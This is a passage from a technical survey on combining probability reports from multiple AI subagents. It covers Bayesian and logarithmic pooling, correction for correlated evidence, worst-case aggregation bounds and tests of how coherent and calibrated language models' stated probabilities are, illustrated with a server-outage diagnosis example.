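A rule that must return 0.5 whenever every agent reports 0.5 would be wrong about these outages. It would be wrong in the opposite direction if B made a separate finding that led it to report (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), just like A. The formula would then give (0.42, 0.54, 0.03), so the leak would fall below 0.5 and the race condition would become the most probable cause.

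### What becomes of the axioms

Once the orchestrator has fixed its prior and its model of the agents, its answer is a function of their reports. That function is a pooling rule, so the impossibility theorems still apply to it. The multiplicative pool, for instance, violates marginalization.

The violation matters less here because the orchestrator's answers are all conditional probabilities from a single joint distribution over causes and reports, which keeps them consistent. If A and B answer only "leak or not", their reports contain less evidence, so the orchestrator should expect to reach a different answer. In the example, if each agent always leans toward one alternative or the other as described, a report that gives only 0.5 for the leak carries no information. An orchestrator that had asked only about leaks would be right to stay at 0.5, because it could not tell the cases where the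 answer is 0.61 from those where it is 0.42.

The order of merging and updating causes no trouble either, provided that the orchestrator tracks who has seen what. With a uniform prior, a log entry that both agents had read earlier pushed the multiplicative pool to 0.855 instead of the correct 0.833, because the orchestrator divided by a prior that did not include the entry. If it also updates the prior on the entry's likelihoods L, it gets

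(A × L) × (B × L) / (p × L) = A × B × L / p

which counts the entry once and gives 0.833. If only A has read the entry, the prior stays as it was and the answer is the same. Dietrich proves that his formula handles both cases whenever the group merges its members' priors with an externally Bayesian rule, such as the logarithmic pool. This does not contradict his later theorem that no rule handles both private and shared information, since that theorem concerns rules that see only the current reports. Here the orchestrator also knows the priors.

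### Counting one agent twice

The derivation treats every report as new evidence, so the multiplicative pool counts the same log again for every extra copy of agent A. With the prior (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the probability of a race condition is 0.40 after one report of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), 0.54 after two and 0.84 after five. Four reports are enough to pass a repair threshold of 0.7.

If the orchestrator knows exactly which evidence the agents share, it can treat that evidence as part of the prior. For two copies of A, the new prior is A's own report, so the combined result is A × A / A = A.

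Usually the overlap is only partial, and the orchestrator has to discount the reports. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives a formula for this. He builds on models by Simon French (1981) and Lindley (1982), which work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In these models, an expert's log-odds follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on whether the event occurs. For n experts who are equally accurate and equally correlated with one another, Bayes' rule gives

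merged log-odds = prior log-odds + w × (sum of each expert's shift from the prior log-odds)

w = κ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here κ measures calibration and is 1 for a well-calibrated expert and lower for an overconfident one. ρ is the correlation between the experts' log-odds once the outcome is fixed. If ρ is 0 and the experts are well calibrated, w is 1 and the formula is the multiplicative pool. If ρ is 1, w is 1/n, so n copies count as one expert.

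For example, suppose two well-calibrated experts start from 50% and report 70% and 80%. If they are independent, the merged probability is 90%. If their correlation ρ is 0.95, it is 76%, close to the simple average of 75%. In the outage, if five agents all returned A's report, the merged probability of the race condition would be 84% if they were independent but only 50% if ρ were 0.5.

The total weight of the experts, n × w, cannot exceed κ/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of well-calibrated agents therefore provides less evidence than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise show that dependent sources are equivalent to fewer independent ones. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses the same factor, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, for the errors of language-model agents that share a base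 model. The correction could be large in practice, since *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three different models.

### A Bayesian orchestrator for AI agents

In the orchestrator that Papamarkou and colleagues propose, a separate control program updates the probabilities of the task's possible outcomes, such as a piece of code passing its tests, so the language models need not reason by Bayes' rule themselves. This makes sense if models are unreliable at updating. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found inaccurate updates across model families and release years. It traced the errors that remained when models reasoned step by step mainly to arithmetic mistakes, which ordinary code does not make.

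The program first needs an observation model, which translates a subagent's message into evidence. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest fitting it on past tasks whose outcomes are known. Given a message, the fitted model returns q(c), the probability of each cause after messages of that kind. Stated probabilities can be part of the message, but the program doesn't take them at face value. It then multiplies its current belief r by the ratio of q to the original prior p:

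new r(c) ∝ r(c) × [q(c) / p(c)]^α

The exponent α reflects how much the program trusts the subagent. The program uses the evidence at full strength when α is 1 and ignores it when α is 0. *Belief at Risk* (2026) uses the same kind of exponent to curb language models' overconfidence in estimating financial risk.

Suppose the program starts from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and agent A writes that it is almost certain of a race condition. After similar messages from A in the past, the cause was a leak 25% of the time, a race condition 60% and an API change 15%. The ratios of q to p are 0.5, 2.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.5, the program takes their square roots, 0.707, 1.549 and 0.775, multiplies them by the prior, and rescales:

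| | Memory leak | Race condition | API change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After it, with α = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| After it, with α = 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Now agent B reports, and the orchestrator uses B's past record to translate the message into (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The probability of the race condition rises to 0.65 if both exponents are 0.5, and to 0.91 if both are 1. If the threshold for a repair is 0.7, the orchestrator keeps asking in the first case and makes the repair in the second.

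The exponents also connect this proposal to the familiar pools. If the program consults each agent once, its final belief is proportional to the product of the terms q^α, times p^(1 − Σα). If the exponents sum to 1, the prior cancels, leaving a logarithmic pool of the recalibrated reports. If every exponent is 1, the result is the multiplicative pool. Kahn's weight lies between the two and moves toward the logarithmic pool as the correlation rises. The choice between the pools therefore depends largely on how much new evidence each extra agent brings.

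Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting the exponents by past performance. Each agent has a cumulative log-loss L, the sum of −log q(true cause) over its past tasks, and receives a share of a fixed total exponent in proportion to e^(−βL), where β sets how strongly errors reduce the share. As they write it, the sum covers only the tasks on which the program consulted that agent, so it penalizes frequent use. If A has answered 100 times with an average loss of 0.5, and B has answered 10 times with an average loss of 1, then with β = 0.1 the less accurate B would receive 98% of the total. Using average losses would avoid this. But individual accuracy still doesn't show which agents are copies, so five copies of a good agent would together receive five times the share of one equally good agent with separate evidence. Dependence has to be measured separately from accuracy. *Copula Models for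 Aggregating Expert Opinions* does this by modeling each source's bias and precision separately from the dependence between sources.

A more general stopping rule than a confidence threshold is to make another call only if its expected benefit outweighs the time and other resources it uses. Suppose the orchestrator gives the race condition a probability of 0.65, and a wrong repair wastes an hour. Repairing the race condition now would then waste 21 minutes on average. Another subagent takes 5 minutes. If its report would cut the chance of a wrong repair from 35% to 20%, it would save 9 minutes on average, so the call is worth making. If the report could not change which repair the orchestrator chooses, it would save nothing, but a threshold of 0.7 would still require the call.

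Papamarkou and colleagues present their examples as starting points, not finished algorithms, and report no experiments. They acknowledge that free-form messages are hard to translate into likelihoods, that repeated calls give correlated evidence, and that calculating the exact value of another call may take too much computation. They recommend recalibrating the observation models as outcomes come in, lowering the exponents when evidence may overlap, estimating the value of a call only one step ahead, and passing the case to a human when confidence is fragile. They grant that simple prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks. Their case is strongest for long tasks in which errors have serious consequences and uncertainty builds up.

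### Multiplying the answers of language models

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues tested a Bayesian method on language models in *Multi-agent decision making* (2026). They start from a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. One source of information is a "garbling" of another if you could produce it from the other by adding noise or discarding detail. Blackwell showed that no rational decision maker, whatever the stakes, can expect to do better with the garbled source than with the original.

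Votes and debates depend on the agents' private information, so they are garblings of it. In the outage, a vote would record only that A and B both favor a leak, and would lose their disagreement about the alternatives. The ideal is to choose the answer that is most probable given everything the agents know. The theorem alone does not rank the product of the agents' reports above a vote, because the product is also a function of their information. The earlier derivation does support the product, since it shows that multiplying the reports loses nothing relevant if the agents' information is conditionally independent.

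Their method, called MA-PoP, has four steps:

1. Each model answers a multiple-choice question five times.
2. A second model scores how well each answer matches each option.
3. A small calibration network turns the scores into probabilities, which the method averages over the five answers.
4. The method multiplies the different models' probabilities, assuming a uniform prior, and picks the option with the highest product.

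The main test used five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the best competing method chosen separately for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Best competing method | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 84.9 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Formal logic | 61.9 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.3 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
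| CSQA (common sense) | 85.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better of two replies) | 56.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 61.7 | 63.7 | 64.7 |

The product scores highest on all six tests, but it leads the next-best method on each by only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, about as much as results vary between runs. No other single method comes close on all six, though. The product averages 76.3%, compared with 74.2% for the best form of debate and 71.7% for majority voting. It also uses about as many tokens as a single round of voting and far fewer than debate.

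When Zhang and colleagues multiplied uncalibrated scores, most of the gain disappeared. The need for calibration makes the comparison with voting less even than it looks, because a calibration network needs training questions with known answers and a plain vote does not.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of double counting. With a uniform prior, multiplying a distribution by itself makes it more extreme but doesn't change which answer ranks first. An orchestrator that acts when a probability crosses a threshold needs the probability itself to be right, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the product is overconfident when the models' knowledge overlaps. For five copies of one model, their method uses a single distribution instead of multiplying.

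### Where the prior and the joint model come from

Dietrich considers the general supra-Bayesian approach infeasible in practice. It requires a prior and the probability of every possible set of reports under each hypothesis, and he sees no clear source for either. Compromising on them might be a harder pooling problem than the original one. The joint model can also be very large. If five subagents each choose among ten possible reports, there are 100,000 combinations, and the orchestrator needs a probability for nearly all of them under each hypothesis.

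Morris tried to avoid this work by deriving a multiplicative rule from axioms. Lindley replied in *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* that one of the axioms was unsatisfactory. Robert Clemen argued in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* that the rule leaves no room for dependence between the decision maker's assessment and the expert's, and that calibrating the expert properly requires the work Morris hoped to avoid. Winkler found in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* that the merged distribution is quite sensitive to dependence.

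An orchestrator is in a better position than a committee, though. Its prior can come from the frequencies of past outages, so nobody has to negotiate it. A company can also rerun the subagents on hundreds of old incidents with known causes, a test few human experts would agree to, and record what each one reports and how often they make mistakes together. Simplifying assumptions reduce the number of quantities to estimate. For a yes-or-no question with five agents, Kahn's model needs 26 numbers: the prior, ten averages, and fifteen variances and covariances. If the agents are interchangeable and unbiased, the prior, κ and ρ are enough.

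An orchestrator that learns from past outcomes may overrate a model whose training data included the published explanation of an old incident. The records also become less useful when the company switches to a new model or the mix of faults changes. And there may be too few examples to fit even a simple statistical model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a pool with one weight per agent, fitted to about 300 examples, did worse on all six benchmarks than the product with every weight fixed at 1. So the reply to Dietrich is convincing for frequent tasks with clear outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests, but much weaker for rare failures.

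Even without good records, an orchestrator can check whether the correlation between its subagents would change its decision. With the prior (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), combining reports A and B gives a leak probability of 0.61 if the agents are independent and 0.556 if they are almost fully redundant. Both are below the repair threshold of 0.7, so the orchestrator should keep investigating whatever the correlation is. With a uniform prior, the probabilities are 0.758 and 0.556, which fall on either side of the threshold. Whether to start the repair then depends on the correlation, so it is worth measuring before acting.

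## What simulations and worst-case analysis say about the wrong rule

An orchestrator that doesn't know how its subagents' evidence overlaps may choose the wrong pooling rule. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, measured how much worse the wrong rule performs. They wrote small programs that generate pairs of reports about a yes-or-no question, along with the true answer. Because they knew how each program worked, they could calculate the correct merged probability for every pair. They then scored each pooling rule over 100,000 rounds.

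### Counting the loss in bits

Their main measure is the logarithmic score, which they explain as a bet at even odds. A bettor splits $100 between yes and no in proportion to the merged probability. If that probability is 0.8, the bettor puts $80 on yes and $20 on no, and ends up with $160 if the answer is yes or $40 if it is no. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the final amount divided by the starting amount, so doubling the money scores +1 bit and halving it scores −1. In this example, the score is 0.68 bits if the answer is yes and −1.32 if it is no. A merged probability of 0.5 always scores zero.

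On average, the correct probability p earns the highest score. An orchestrator that uses q instead loses, per round,

p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the earlier case where two independent reports of 0.8 justified 0.94, an orchestrator that averaged would lose 0.12 bits.

The table shows the average loss, in bits per round, in three of the settings. The multiplicative pool assumes even prior odds.

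| Setting | Average | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible readings of the question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, with doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In the first setting, the question is ambiguous, like the server log without a time zone. For example, "Cambridge" might be equally likely to mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of yes is 0.3 on one reading and 0.8 on the other, averaging correctly gives 0.55, while multiplying gives 0.63. Over many such questions, multiplying scored worse than always answering 50%.

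In the second setting, one model might see an image and the other the accompanying text. Multiplying is exact here, as the derivation of the multiplicative pool shows. The loss from averaging is small in each round but compounds, so after 100 rounds a bettor who averages has about 1/478 as much money as one who multiplies. Multiplying also produces a loss if the orchestrator forgets to divide by the prior. With a prior of 30%, that loss was 0.056 bits.

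In the third setting, both agents are overconfident. Each doubles its log-odds, so an agent whose evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1 reports 16 to 1. The combined evidence of two such agents justifies odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. The logarithmic pool returns 16 to 1, while multiplying the reported odds gives 256 to 1.

The logarithmic pool's largest loss in the table is 0.070 bits, compared with 0.089 for averaging and 0.118 for multiplying. It is therefore a reasonable default for an orchestrator that can't tell which of the three settings it is in, although other settings could change the ranking.

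Probabilities are harder to combine when agents share some of their evidence. Tammet and colleagues gave two agents a shared finding that was right 80% of the time, and gave each a private finding that was right 75% of the time. They multiplied both agents' log-odds by the same coefficient (0.5 for the logarithmic pool, 1 for the multiplicative pool) and added the results. The best coefficient, 0.6, still lost 0.044 bits.

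Most of that loss comes from cases where both private findings contradict the shared one. Suppose the shared finding favors a memory leak by 4 to 1 and each private finding counts against it by 3 to 1. Each agent's odds are then 4 to 3, so both report 57%. All three findings together give odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. No positive coefficient can turn two reports of 57% into 31%, so the orchestrator needs to know which evidence the agents share.

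### Why accuracy tests miss the difference

Tammet and colleagues prove that for two reports, the equal-weight average, the logarithmic pool and the multiplicative pool always fall on the same side of 50%. Call the reports p and q. The average is above 1/2 exactly when p + q > 1. The multiplicative pool is above 1/2 exactly when

p × q > (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The right-hand side equals 1 − p − q + p × q, so this condition also reduces to p + q > 1. The logarithmic pool compares the square roots of the same two products, and taking square roots doesn't change which is larger. With reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the three rules give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63, so all three lead to a yes.

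A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong therefore gives all three rules the same score, even in a setting where a bettor using one of them would lose nearly everything.

With three reports, the average can favor a different answer from the logarithmic and multiplicative pools. If the reports are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.25, the average is 0.48, while the logarithmic pool gives 0.52 and the multiplicative pool 0.56. But with equal weights and a uniform prior, the logarithmic and multiplicative pools always favor the same answer, however many agents and options there are. So the accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues got by multiplying five models' probabilities support an equal-weight logarithmic pool of the same probabilities just as well.

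The result also depends on even prior odds. With a prior of 0.8, the multiplicative pool turns two reports of 0.6 into 0.36.

### Decisions with unequal costs

The differences return when an orchestrator acts at a threshold other than 50%. Tammet and colleagues also tested a system that either sends an answer to a human reviewer or releases it. A review costs a fraction c of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a fault exceeds c. They counted the avoidable expense, which is the cost beyond what someone who knew which answers were faulty would have paid.

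With independent evidence and c = 0.5, the three rules tied. With c = 0.2, multiplying had the lowest loss any forecast could achieve, 0.165 per answer, where releasing a faulty answer counts as a loss of 1. Averaging and the logarithmic pool had higher losses; Tammet and colleagues give 0.182 as an example. Suppose two agents each report a 30% chance of a fault. The correct merged probability is 15.5%, so the system should release the answer, but the average of 30% triggers an unnecessary review. When reviews carry a high loss and c is 0.8, averaging can instead skip a review that is needed. Two reports of 70% justify a merged probability of 84.5%, which calls for a review, but the average of 70% releases the answer. When the reports describe two readings of a question, averaging is best and multiplying has a higher loss at both thresholds.

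*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when models make the same mistakes, adding more of them to a committee can't bring a majority vote's error down to zero. Shared errors can also change how many votes the committee should require before it acts.

### Reasoning chains that share steps

Averaging is a poor choice when an orchestrator has several arguments for one conclusion and wants the probability that at least one is sound. For two independent attempts at a task, averaging lost 0.214 bits in the simulations. If the attempts succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86.

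The calculation changes when arguments share steps. Suppose subagents A, B and C each argue that a patch is safe. Each argument has three steps, each step is right with probability 0.85, and all the steps are independent. Each argument is then sound with probability 0.85³ = 0.614. (Independence matters even within one argument. By a formula in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), the probability could otherwise be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.85.)

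A and B have one step in common, B and C have a different one in common, and A and C have none. A and B are both sound if their five distinct steps are all right, which has probability 0.444. The same is true of B and C. For A and C, which have six distinct steps, it is 0.377, and for all three arguments, with seven, it is 0.321. The probability that at least one is sound is

3 × 0.614 − (0.444 + 0.444 + 0.377) + 0.321 = 0.898

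An orchestrator might instead merge A and B first, which gives 0.785, and then merge that number with C. Correcting for the step that B and C share then gives 0.832, which is too low because the correction treats the whole of "A or B" as dependent on that step, when A could be sound without it. Ignoring the shared step gives 0.917, which is too high.

The orchestrator should therefore keep a list of the steps behind each argument and merge all the arguments at once. The number of terms roughly doubles with each added argument, reaching 1,023 for ten, so large sets need approximations. The result is only the probability that at least one argument holds up, and a patch could be safe even if every argument for it fails.

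### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

An agent is calibrated if the events to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove that a weighted average of calibrated agents' probabilities is never itself calibrated, as long as the forecasts differ and at least two have positive weight. The average is also less sharp than it should be, meaning it stays too far from 0 and 1.

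For example, suppose two agents start from even odds and each see an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each reports 0.8 or 0.2, and each is calibrated. When both report 0.8, the average is also 0.8, but the event happens 94% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. Overall, the true probability is about 1.5 times as far from 50% as the average is.

The problem also occurs when the evidence is not independent. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves more generally that the average's underconfidence grows in proportion to how much the forecasts disagree. Ranjan and Gneiting recommend correcting the average with an adjustable curve based on the beta distribution.

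The theorem is consistent with the Cambridge example, where averaging was exact, because the agents in that example are calibrated only for their own reading of the question. When they report 0.3 and 0.8, the answer is yes 55% of the time, which matches neither report. If an orchestrator's records show that each subagent is calibrated on the question as asked, and the subagents still disagree, a plain average can't be exactly right.

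### How far to extremize

To extremize, an orchestrator must decide how far to move the average. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, consider rules of the form

merged estimate = prior + d × (average − prior)

With d = 1, this is the plain average. In one of their examples, a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two agents each see one flip land heads and estimate the chance at 2/3. If they saw different flips, the combined evidence is two heads, which gives 3/4, so d should be 1.5. If they saw the same flip, the estimate should stay at 2/3, so d should be 1.

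When the overlap is unknown, Neyman and Roughgarden choose the d with the best guarantee. They measure how much a rule reduces the squared error compared with using the prior alone, as a share of the reduction possible with all the agents' evidence.

| Number of agents | Guarantee from picking one at random | Guarantee from averaging | Guarantee from extremizing | Factor d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
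| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |

As the number of agents grows, the factor approaches √3 (about 1.73). It levels off because the same factor has to work both when agents have separate evidence, where the right factor can be as large as the number of agents, and when they have identical evidence, where no extremizing is needed. Neyman and Roughgarden note that the result agrees with earlier empirical work on extremizing.

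The guarantee requires evidence that meets a condition called projective substitutes. Roughly, an additional finding must be worth less the more the group already knows. The example of the two connector types violates this condition because each agent's fact was useless without the other's, and no factor helps there.

The orchestrator must also know the prior, because the rule moves the average away from the prior, not from 50%. Suppose memory leaks caused 80% of past outages and two agents' reports average 0.7. With d = 1.29, the rule lowers the probability of a leak to 0.67, because the agents have found evidence against a leak. Moving the average away from 50% by the same factor would raise it to 0.76, and an orchestrator that starts repairs at 0.7 would then start the wrong one. The theory covers estimates of any quantity and doesn't keep results within the range of a probability, so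 the orchestrator has to cap any result above 1.

### When the prior is unknown too

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) analyzes what an orchestrator can guarantee if it sees only the reports. It measures a rule by its worst-case regret, where regret is the expected squared distance between the rule's output and the probability that an ideal observer with all the evidence would give.

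If the evidence can be related in any way, no rule has a lower worst-case regret than always answering 50%, which has a regret of 0.25. The worst case is again one in which two facts are uninformative separately but together determine the answer. If the evidence is conditionally independent, averaging has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, which occurs when one agent knows nothing and reports 0.5 while the other knows the answer and reports 0 or 1. The average is then off by 0.25, which squared is 0.0625.

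In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) reduce this to 0.0255 with a rule that adds the two agents' log-odds and multiplies the sum by 0.585. They prove that no rule can get below 0.0234 in their setting, where even complete evidence may leave the outcome uncertain. For reports of 0.7 and 0.8, their rule gives 0.79. Its coefficient is much closer to the logarithmic pool's 0.5 than to the multiplicative pool's 1, which again favors the logarithmic pool as a starting point when little is known.

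The prior matters even more with many agents than it did with Dietrich's two jurors. Ten independent reports of 0.7 justify 0.99 if the prior was 0.6, but only 0.02 if it was 0.8. Arieli and colleagues show that the lowest possible regret rises toward 0.25 as the number of agents grows. An orchestrator with many subagents may gain more from finding out the prior than from adding another report.

The orchestrator can also ask one subagent to predict another's report. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows that the answer can reveal what information they share. Suppose three subagents estimate how many minutes longer than usual a recovery will take. All of them know of a problem that adds 10 minutes. Their private findings change the estimate by +5, −3 and +8, so they report 15, 7 and 18. The correct total is 20, but the reports alone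 don't show how much of each is shared. When the orchestrator asks the first subagent to predict the second's report, the first answers 10, because it expects the second's private finding to make no difference on average. The orchestrator can then subtract 10 from each report, add up the private findings and count the shared 10 minutes once.

More complicated overlaps can require as many questions as there are agents. The method also assumes that each agent knows what kind of evidence the others have, but a subagent working in its own context window may not know this. An orchestrator could get some of the same information more directly by recording which files each subagent opened.

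### Learning the weights from outcomes

If the orchestrator later learns the true answer to each question, it can use those answers to adjust its weights. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives a method for the logarithmic pool. The method starts with equal weights and, after each outcome, shifts them in the direction that would have given the true answer a higher probability. Its regret is the total extra logarithmic loss compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight. Over T questions, the expected regret grows no faster than √T × log T, so the average regret per question tends to zero.

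This guarantee needs an assumption about the agents, because a single extreme report can make a logarithmic pool's loss arbitrarily large. If an agent with half the weight gives the true answer a probability of e^(−T), the pool's loss on that question is about T/2. If the other agent is perfect from then on, the method can never make up that loss relative to weights that ignored the first agent from the start. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that every agent is calibrated, so that outcomes an agent considers almost impossible almost never happen. Approximate calibration is enough, provided that no agent understates a probability by more than a constant factor. A subagent that rounds small probabilities down to zero violates even this condition.

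The bound is also very loose for small samples. With two agents and two possible answers, the constants in the proof keep the bound on average regret above 1 per question until the orchestrator has seen more than 600 million outcomes. Always answering 50% has a loss of only 0.69 per question. The method may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful result after a few hundred incidents.

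Even the best weights can't correct the wrong rule. Because they sum to 1, two identical reports still can't reinforce each other.

### Which setting a real team is in

Tammet and colleagues give each rule the overlap, distortion or case probabilities it needs, and do not study how to estimate them from data. The worst-case results avoid the need for these estimates by covering every setting in some class, but an orchestrator still has to decide which class fits its subagents.

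Model names alone are not enough to decide how to weight the agents. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes reducing the weights of agents that share a base model until the group counts as about one vote. But *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that most of the errors shared by copies of a model came from cases that were hard for all of them, and that mixing different models did not remove those errors.

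Agreement between subagents is also ambiguous. If two of them report odds of 16 to 1, they may be calibrated copies, or they may have independent evidence and each report double the log-odds it supports. The correct merged probability is 0.94 in both cases. If a third agent of the same kind also reports 16 to 1, the answer stays at 0.94 for copies but rises to 0.985 for independent agents. Past outcomes can distinguish the two cases, because events given odds of 16 to 1 happen 94% of the time if the agents are calibrated but only 80% of the time if they double their log-odds. An orchestrator should therefore check each subagent's calibration before interpreting their agreement.

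## How far subagents' stated probabilities can be trusted

The pooling theorems assume that each report is a coherent probability distribution, and most of the formulas also depend on how the agents' errors are related. Researchers have measured both for language models.

### Whether the numbers fit together

Suppose a subagent gives a memory leak a probability of 0.6 and estimates that a restart will work with probability 0.9 if there is a leak and 0.2 if there isn't. By the law of total probability, its probability that a restart will work should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the subagent answers 0.75 when asked directly, the orchestrator's conclusion depends on which questions the orchestrator asked.

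Potash (2026) ran this test on seven models in *Latent Coherence*. Each question came with a short set of records, such as an inspection log pointing to one of three faults. In separate calls, the model estimated the probability of an event, of each possible hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate of the event's probability differed from the one implied by the other estimates by less than 2 percentage points on average. In log-odds, the gap was at least twice as large for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler problems when the records gave every number. They were less coherent on claims made up of several linked parts, particularly Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 when they also had to turn words like "usually" into numbers. DeepSeek V4-Pro made some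 persistent errors even when every number was given.

Some of this incoherence is noise. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's gaps were the same size on average, but part of the gap persisted whatever the wording.

An orchestrator can calculate the gap without knowing the true answer, so it can use the gap to decide which reports to question. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. Direct answers with a large gap were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth, in log-odds, as those with a small gap. Part of this relationship is automatic, because two answers that disagree can't both be right.

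*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's stated probabilities. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 that a stock's return would fall in each of two neighboring ranges, which sum to 0.7833, but a probability of 0.8167 that it would fall in either. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range gains (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 = 0.011 whatever the return is.

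Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in coherence. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. The models were also less coherent on questions that linked two stocks or several days, which is the kind of question an orchestrator has to ask to get a full world model.

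The guaranteed profit also equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the numbers coherent. In the example, raising each part by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 is enough. An orchestrator could do this automatically, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cautions that simple corrections can improve one forecast while making another worse. Suppose a subagent gives recovery within one hour a probability of 0.5 and recovery within two hours only 0.4. Setting both to 0.45 removes the contradiction, but if 0.5 was right for one hour, the correction has made that forecast wrong. It would be better to ask the subagent about both deadlines again.

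### Whether beliefs move only with evidence

The same law applies to beliefs over time. Suppose a subagent gives a leak a probability of 0.7 and is about to run a memory test. A positive result would raise the probability to 0.9, and a negative one would lower it to 0.4. For these numbers to be consistent, the subagent must expect a positive result with probability 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. If it thought a positive result more likely than that, it should already be above 0.7. This is called the martingale property:

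E[future belief | present belief] = present belief

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a test with four steps:

1. A model reasons step by step about a question, such as whether an event will happen.
2. A second model reads the reasoning and rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supports a "yes" at each stage.
3. The researchers subtract each earlier rating from the later one to get the change in belief.
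4. Over many questions, they fit the line: change = M × earlier belief + constant.

For a Bayesian reasoner, M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 moves upward by 0.06 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.2. A positive M means that a model's reasoning tends to reinforce whatever it believed at the start. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.04 for event forecasts, 0.09 for decisions on academic papers and 0.10 for value-laden questions. The effect can build up over several steps. Forecasts were less accurate in setups where M was further from zero. The six models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 4, so newer ones may do better.

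A good score doesn't prove that an agent uses evidence well. An agent that ignores all evidence never changes its mind, so it gets a perfect score of zero. An agent that always drifts upward by the same amount also gets zero, because the drift changes only the constant. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) adds that noisy measurements of belief bias the score. If the first rating is too high by chance, the change that follows looks too small, which pushes M down. The real entrenchment may therefore be stronger than the published figures show.

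In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view but no new evidence. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. An orchestrator that asks a subagent to reconsider several times in one conversation should therefore not treat early changes in the subagent's probabilities as information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates became less Bayesian as an interaction went on, which supports having a separate program do the updating.

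### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model can state a probability in its answer, as in "80% likely to be a leak". It also assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word, as it writes. Potash's test used stated probabilities, while the test with Llama-3.1-8B used token probabilities.

The two can differ in either direction. After a page of reasoning that ends with "so the cause must be a memory", the next word is almost certainly "leak", even if the reasoning was weak. Papamarkou and colleagues note that token probabilities can also be spread out when the model is confident of its answer. The model might split the probability among "memory leak", "leaked memory" and "heap exhaustion", for example. Multiple-choice labels avoid this problem but have others. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a label such as "A" can gain probability regardless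 of what it stands for, and the most probable first token may not match the answer the model then writes.

A subagent's stated confidence at least refers to the event the orchestrator needs to predict. How much the orchestrator should trust it depends on how often such statements have been right in the past.

### Overconfident about tasks, cautious about events

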